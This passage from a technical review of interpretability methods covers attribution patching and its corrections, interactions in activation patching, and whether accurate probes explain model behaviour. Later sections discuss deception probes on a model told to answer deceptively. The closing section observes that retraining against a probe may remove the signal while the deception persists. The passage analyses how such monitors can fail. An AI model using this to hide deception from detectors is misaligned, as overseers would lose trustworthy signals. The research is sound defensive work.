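Despite the weak match, attribution patching was good at finding *circuits*, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. On two of three tasks, its rankings agreed with published circuits better than those of an established search method, and it used a small fraction of the computation. Finding a circuit only requires the important connections to score higher than the rest, so errors in the size of each effect do little harm. On one task, only six connections outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues point out that the published circuits are also imperfect, because people found them by hand.

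Layer normalisation was one suspected source of the errors, because it makes the effect of each component depend on all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without it. The models got only slightly worse at predicting text. A simpler method, which measures each head's direct contribution to a logit, had an error of about 49% in the original small model and no error once layer normalisation was removed. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, so most of its error in GPT-2 probably has another source.

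### Saturation and cancellation

*AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) identifies two ways attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation in the attention softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores of 5 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.993, and the derivative of this weight with respect to its score is only 0.0066. If a patch lowers the score from 5 to −5, the gradient-based estimate of the fall in weight is $10 \times 0.0066$, or about 0.07. The weight actually falls by 0.99, because nearly all the attention moves to the other position.

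To remedy this, they compute this one step exactly. They recalculate the attention weights with the patched value, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient through the rest of the network. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other problem is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 10,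 so the average can't be close to zero. However, a component whose effects really do cancel will also get a clearly positive score.

Tests of the combined method, AtP*, used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and measured the computation needed to find the most important components and confirm them by activation patching. Plain attribution patching already needed less computation than every alternative tested, and AtP* needed even less. AtP* missed a small minority of components. In the plotted example, most of the improvement in the attention layers came from the softmax correction.

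These results are about finding components, and Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence on how close the estimated sizes are to the true ones. They also found that cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it, but an explanation of a single answer can't use that averaging.

Patching results also depend on the prompt that supplies the replacement activations, much as input attributions depend on the baseline. If a head's query (the vector used to determine where it attends) is the same in both prompts, patching it changes nothing, no matter how important the query is to the answer.

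### Self-repair in attention

Activation patching can also show no effect for a part of the model that matters. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same content. The weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values at the three positions are (1, 1, 0), so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores shifts all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Only removing both changes the output. The two scores are redundant, as two inputs can be, but here the softmax creates the redundancy inside the model.

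The gradient is zero too. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is how much the final output depends on that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(v_j - \sum_k s_k v_k\Big).$$

In the example this is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. Attribution patching agrees exactly with activation patching, and both give each position zero credit. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. The prisoner would have died if only one of them had fired, but both are responsible.

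Their method, *gradient interaction modifications* (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. It recalculates the softmax with a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. It treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant, and it halves the gradient to each activation where the model multiplies two together. If the third position in the example has an attention score 6 below the others, the higher temperature raises the gradient for the first position from about 0.0006 to 0.006. This is still tiny next to the joint effect of 1, so the temperature change only partly corrects the problem.

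To test GIM on input attribution, Edin and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens cumulatively and measured the average fall in the output as a share of its original value. On fact-checking questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the fall was 0.69 for GIM, compared with 0.46 for gradient times input, 0.50 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation. GIM scored best on most combinations of model and dataset, though its lead over AttnLRP was often small or absent. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the temperature change sometimes made the results worse. That model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models', but the researchers could not establish that this was why. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown the gains came from correcting self-repair.

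### Second-order corrections

A gradient describes a straight line, so a natural improvement is to account for the curve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect of changing an activation $a$ by $\delta$ as

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $M$ is the output and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, and their correction adds the second. For large changes they divide the path into several steps and apply the correction at each. In the softmax example, where the true change was −0.99, attribution patching gives −0.07, a single corrected step gives −0.39 and five steps give −0.99.

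Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network along the path was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is compatible with the success of the softmax correction in AtP*, because that correction applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads and neurons.

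The table gives the average error on the five most important heads or neurons, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". In the factual task, the model recalls a fact, and the researchers replace one word of the prompt at random.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | GIM |
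| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |

Five steps removed most of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama, but very little of the error on facts. A single step more than doubled the error on Pythia, because the change in the activation was too large for a quadratic curve to fit. According to the paper's text, one step reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90%. But in its main table, the reductions in cases where one step helped range from 4% to 92%, and only one exceeds 62%.

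GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, although Edin and colleagues found it more faithful than other methods. The tests differ in what they remove. Zhang and Wang patch one component at a time, so a component with a working substitute has a true effect near zero, and a method that gives it credit is wrong. Edin and colleagues remove many tokens together, which rewards a method for crediting both the component and its substitute. Which ranking to use depends on which kind of change the explanation should predict.

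The corrections can make the rankings of individual components more accurate. In GPT-2, a head in layer 4 that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves the head up to 12th.

It is harder to see when the method would save computation. Correcting one component takes two backward passes for a single step and ten for five steps, while patching it directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to identify which components need correcting, and report that correcting only those gives 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But the score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate, so anyone who has computed it already has the correction. The 28% figure seems to leave out the computation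 needed for the score. Confirming the top candidates by activation patching, as Kramár and colleagues do, looks like a better use of the same computation.

Zhang and Wang also describe a learned correction, Guided-AP, which avoids the computation needed to treat every component separately. It measures the true effects of a few components by activation patching, learns the pattern in the errors, and uses it to adjust the estimates for the others. Arora and colleagues train a mask, but it gives a single ranking for a whole task, so it can't explain a particular answer.

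### Interactions between components

Even exact activation patching, done one component at a time, does not determine what happens when two components change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how large this gap can be. Suppose that head A feeds into head B, and that the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their outputs, both 0 on the original prompt. When a patch changes $a$, the model recomputes B and gets $b = a$. Two possible mechanisms for the final output are $y = b$ and $y = b + 3a(b - a)$.

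| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y = b$ | $y = b + 3a(b-a)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The extra term is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = a$, and patching one head at a time only produces states that meet one of these conditions. This data therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms, however much of it we collect, even though B has a different effect in each. Raising $b$ by 1 always raises the output by 1 in the first mechanism, but raises it by 4 in the second when $a = 1$.

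Kadu and colleagues calculate how many mechanisms could go undetected in this way if the connections between heads are linear. With two heads, a cubic function has ten coefficients, and patching one head at a time determines only seven combinations of them, so 30% of the possibilities are invisible. With five heads, the figure rises to 71.4%. Patching misses less when the connections are of other kinds. When the connection is a normalisation step, the simplest invisible terms are of degree five, and when it is a softmax with two positions, no polynomial term is completely invisible.

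In the 185 runs that the researchers analysed on real models (GPT-2 and two Qwen models), patching one component at a time always detected some of the interaction, but often very little. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they had predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both sites than when they patched one at a time.

Changing one attention head can alter another head's effect on the output, but such interactions aren't necessarily present. Kadu and colleagues tested one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2, from the circuit for the name task. They measured the later head's effect on the output, changed the earlier head, and measured the effect again. It differed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a repetition on 24 new prompts also met the limits they had set in advance. For this pair, the usual assumption that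 a head's effect carries over was nearly correct. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, so researchers checking for interactions elsewhere will have to choose which pairs to test.

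## Whether an accurate detector explains the behaviour

When a detector is nearly always right, it is tempting to conclude that its signal explains the behaviour. The argument goes like this:

1. The signal separates cases of the behaviour from other cases.
2. The signal comes from inside the model.
3. A signal from inside the model could not separate the cases unless it tracked the cause of the behaviour.
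4. So the signal explains the behaviour.

Many detectors satisfy the first two premises, but the third is false. A clear counterexample comes from *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a probe could find statements in a summary that the source article doesn't support. A version of GPT-4.1 wrote the statements, either keeping to the article or adding a made-up detail. The researchers then gave the article and the summary to a different model, from Google's Gemma 2 family, and trained a linear probe on its activation at the final full stop. The probe had F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles. Gemma's activations can't have caused the made-up details, because GPT-4.1 had already written them. The activations reflected evidence in the text. A model's activations also reflect the text it has written so far, so a probe on the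 model that wrote the summary could succeed for the same reason.

### Topic, date and source

A signal can also track something that merely accompanies the behaviour, as when some detectors tracked the names in the quirky models' prompts. Yu and colleagues tested whether passages had been in a model's training data, and found that the length signal on Mistral 7B mostly reflected topic. Its AUROC fell from 0.929 to 0.580 when they matched the two groups of passages by topic.

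The paper paired each training passage with the most similar unseen passage, as measured by a text-embedding model, which raised the average similarity from 0.32 to 0.51. (Elsewhere it puts the drop for lengths at 0.08 to 0.21, which doesn't match the Mistral figures.) Displacement along a single direction held up much better after matching, with AUROCs of 0.921 on Qwen2.5 14B, 0.842 on Mistral and 0.726 on Llama 3.1 8B.

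However, the passages are matched by topic but not by date, and all the unseen ones are newer than the training ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that groups like these can be separated without the model, by telling whether a text is older or newer than the cutoff. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), detection generally improved as the unseen papers came from later months. A classifier that sees only the text of the passages would have been a useful check, but Yu and colleagues' baselines don't include one.

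Their detector also failed on a second benchmark, MIMIR, where its AUROC was between 0.485 and 0.552. They say the two groups of passages in MIMIR come from different collections, and that this hides the effect of training. This seems backwards, because a difference between collections should make the groups easier to separate. One would expect a result near chance if the groups were alike in every way, including whether the models had seen them.

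*CheckMIABench* (2026) provides a cleaner test by using Pythia models saved shortly before the end of their first pass through the training data, and comparing passages from before and after the save. Both groups come from the same collection, so they should differ only in whether the model has seen them. A classifier that counts words scored 0.505, and none of the standard detection methods did significantly better than 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Displacement would be worth testing on the same passages.

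### Adding noise and patching

Controls remove only the confounds that someone has thought of. An intervention tests the third premise more directly, because researchers change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

Yu and colleagues added random noise to whole blocks of layers. At every token, they replaced the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \varepsilon\,\sigma\,z,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's activations, $z$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. They then measured how much the detector's AUROC changed.

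| Model | Layers with noise | Change at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Change at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25–31 (chosen block) | −0.001 | −0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers (control) | −0.387 | −0.405 |
| Mistral 7B | 14–22 (chosen block) | −0.025 | −0.045 |
| Mistral 7B | Early layers (control) | −0.285 | −0.260 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4–8 (chosen block) | −0.408 | −0.391 |
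| Qwen2.5 14B | 19–23 (chosen block) | −0.032 | −0.054 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the chosen blocks help carry the information. For Llama, they infer that the information is spread over layers 25–31 because noise in that block had about twenty times the effect of noise in layer 28 alone. But the noise in the block was five times as strong. At the same strength, noise in the block and noise in the single layer each lowered the AUROC by 0.001.

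The controls don't show that the chosen blocks are special, either. Noise in the early layers did far more damage on Llama and Mistral, and Qwen's block at layers 4–8 is also early. The large drop on Qwen may only reflect noise spreading to later layers, as with the noise at layer 6 alone. A better control would have been a block of later layers that were uninformative for detection.

A bigger problem is that Yu and colleagues measured whether the detector still worked rather than whether the model's answer changed. Noise in the layers a detector reads, or in earlier ones, will often make the detector less accurate whether or not the model uses the information the detector reads. So these experiments can't show that the information affects what the model writes.

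They also patched the last token's activation at one layer, replacing it with its value from the run without the passage, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.01. They suggest that later layers restored the information, which is plausible because attention can copy it again from the other tokens. If so, the result doesn't show whether the layer mattered, because patching one position would have had little effect either way.

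### Removing what a probe reads

Palit and colleagues measured the model's output as well as the probe's score. For each prompt they built two attribution graphs, one tracing what produced the score and the other what produced the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma 2 2B and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose next token changed.

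| Probe | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic text | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Positive sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| True statements | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the probe-only features greatly changed the score, but on toxic text and sentiment it never changed the next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce output.

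That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, partly because of how the features were chosen. A probe-only feature by definition contributed too little to the next token to be in that token's graph, so we would expect the token to stay the same when the feature is removed. The next token also isn't the behaviour that the probe is meant to detect. Recognising an insult may have no effect on the next word and still determine whether the model refuses a request two sentences later.

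When Palit and colleagues removed the features that the truth probe shares with the model's output, the probe's score nearly vanished and two thirds of the next tokens changed, so this probe depends partly on features that the output also uses. But there were about 190 shared features per prompt, and they don't report the effect of removing the same number at random.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did include a random control. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. A probe direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. To remove a direction $w$ of length 1 from an activation, one subtracts the part that lies along it:

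$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w .$$

They also removed features of a sparse autoencoder, 16 at a time.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features aligned with the probe and with a high gradient for the answer | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

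Removing the direction changed about twenty times as many answers as removing random features, so the direction clearly affects the answers. But alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features mattered. The most aligned features made up more of the activation than those in the third row (13.9% of its length against 5.7%), yet removing them changed half as many answers. A feature can point in the probe's direction and hardly ever be active. Choosing features by how much they add to the score avoids this problem, which is probably why the second row does so well.

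Even so, more than 80% of the answers stayed the same without the direction. One reason may be that the answers didn't depend much on truth. In a breakdown of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710, even though its activations separated true from false almost perfectly. Removing the 16 features in the third row didn't make the model more honest either. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Someone who saw only the AUROC of 0.98 would have badly overestimated how much of the model's behaviour the probe explained.

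*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found an even wider gap between what probes can read and what a model uses. It studied two-layer models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information had almost no effect on performance. Blocking only the attention connection to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse. Larger models may rely more on the information that probes can read.

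### Steering along a hallucination probe

Instead of removing a direction, a researcher can push the activations along it. O'Neill and colleagues did this with a hallucination probe trained on layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B. As the model began to write a summary, they added

$$\alpha\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

to the layer's activation once, with $\alpha$ between −60 and 60. They generated 128 summaries at each strength, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each contained anything that the article didn't support.

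| Strength $\alpha$ | Summaries with unsupported claims | Repetition rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +60 | 86% | Under 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

O'Neill and colleagues take this as proof that the direction is causal. It does affect the output, but the effect on repetition suggests that the direction may not represent hallucination. A repetitive summary makes few new claims, so it has fewer chances to make a false one. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a similar probe on a million unrelated passages, repetitive text also scored lowest. The direction might instead measure how much the text introduces new material rather than repeating earlier words, which would correlate with hallucination in their training data and produce the same steering results. They also report no test with a random direction of the same length, and a large enough push in many directions could damage a summary.

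Steering that changes nothing is just as hard to interpret. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers pushed activations along the gradient of a probe that predicts the model's final answer. In a check planned beforehand, they applied the method at the point where the model states its answer, to see whether it could change an answer at all. It changed none of the 400 answers tested, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Detection Without Correction*, steering along probe directions corrected no false answers. This result calls for the same caution, because the directions may have been irrelevant, or the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

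### Causes that make poor detectors

A poor detector can also measure a real cause of the behaviour. Suppose a model can produce a deceptive answer by either of two routes, and uses each for half of its deceptive answers. A signal that measures the first route perfectly is high for half of the deceptive answers, and low for the other half and for all honest answers. Its AUROC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Yet blocking the first route would have prevented the deception in every case where the signal is high. If both routes are active at once, blocking only one has no effect, as with two redundant inputs.

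Some causes of a behaviour are useless for detecting it. If the model can't write any answer without a certain attention head, that head is a cause of every false answer and every true one. Its activity could be the same in both, in which case a detector that used it would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts shapes and found a mismatch between how well probes could read the count from activations and whether those activations affected the model's output. In the middle layers, replacing one shape's activation with its activation from an image with a different number of shapes could change the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes on the same activations predicted the count poorly. In the final layers, probes were over 90% accurate, but replacing the activations no longer changed the count. The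 comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes had to name the exact number from 1 to 10, while replacing activations only had to shift the output. With three or four shapes, replacing activations often moved the count only part of the way, so the middle layers may hold a rough signal that can influence the model but is too imprecise for the probe.

Attribution scores can also be wrong as explanations and still work well in a detector. Suppose that changing where a head attends would lower the answer's logit by 3 when the answer is false and by 1 when it is true. The head's attention is saturated in the false answers, so attribution patching estimates these effects as 0.2 and 0.9. The estimates wrongly make the head look less important in false answers, but a detector that flags estimates below 0.5 would make no mistakes, because the error is consistent within each class. If saturation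 varied from one false answer to the next, the estimates for the two classes would overlap and the detector would get worse.

### Evidence about causes, and where to look

Detection can still help explain a behaviour. If a signal keeps working when researchers change the topic, wording and format, it could be tracking fewer things, one of which is the cause of the behaviour. Interventions sometimes confirm that it is tracking the cause. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on a single direction was 100% accurate at layer 5 of Chameleon 7B, and intervening along that direction had its largest effect at the same layer. The probe alone would not have singled out layer 5, because it was informative at every layer from 0 to 15. Whether an intervention works also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts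 in Language Models* (2026) could read relations between concepts and their categories in four models, but the directions it found gave only weak control over the words that Qwen3 14B predicted.

A more modest use of attribution is to show an investigator where to look after a detector flags a report. A probe outputs one number for a report that may be thousands of words long. Attribution can point to a few words or attention heads, and the investigator can then delete the words or patch the heads to see whether they matter. This is useful as long as the attribution is right often enough to save time.

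Attribution can also show what a detector responds to. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recognise 16 relations between two things in a text, such as a bridge that crosses a river. The probes read the outputs of attention heads, which are sums over earlier tokens, so each probe's score could be divided exactly among the tokens. They stress that this explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. They used it to check whether the probes relied on words typical of a relation, such as "bridge", and found that 5% to 8% of wrong predictions closely tracked such words. The true share could be higher, because their criterion was strict and nearly half of the positive contributions to the score came from words typical of the predicted relation.

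Palit and colleagues found more obvious shortcuts by inspecting the features behind their probes. One of the main features in the truth probe's graphs responds to place names, and many of the training statements were about cities. One feature, which appeared in 87 of 100 sentiment graphs, was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews. These findings help in deciding whether to trust a probe on new data, even if they don't explain why the model writes what it does.

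### Which uses need a cause

An operator who has 100,000 agent reports and time to read 500 needs a detector only to predict which reports are likely to show the behaviour. Prediction is also enough for deciding when to pause an agent for human approval or send a doubtful answer to a slower check. For these uses, the signal can be a cause, an effect or a side effect of the behaviour, as long as it correlates with the behaviour in the data the operator sees. The operator has to check that correlation again whenever the users, prompts or model change, because a correlation that depends on topic or wording can disappear without warning.

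Someone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know its cause. Telling a user which sentence of a prompt to rewrite implies that rewriting it would change the answer, and editing a feature out of a model implies that the feature was responsible. Saying that a model lied, as opposed to being mistaken, is also a causal claim, because it means that the model represented the truth and something else led it to answer differently. The truth probe in Gemma 2 9B supports only the claim that the model represented the truth.

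The distinction matters most when developers use a detector to judge whether a fix has worked. Suppose they retrain a model until a probe no longer detects deception. The deception may be gone if the probe was detecting its cause, but if the probe was detecting something that only accompanied the deception, retraining may have removed that signal and left the behaviour unchanged. Palit and colleagues lowered the toxicity score by 60% without changing any next token, so a large fall in a probe's score does not show which of these happened. The developers would have to test the behaviour itself, in situations where they can check whether the model's answers are true.
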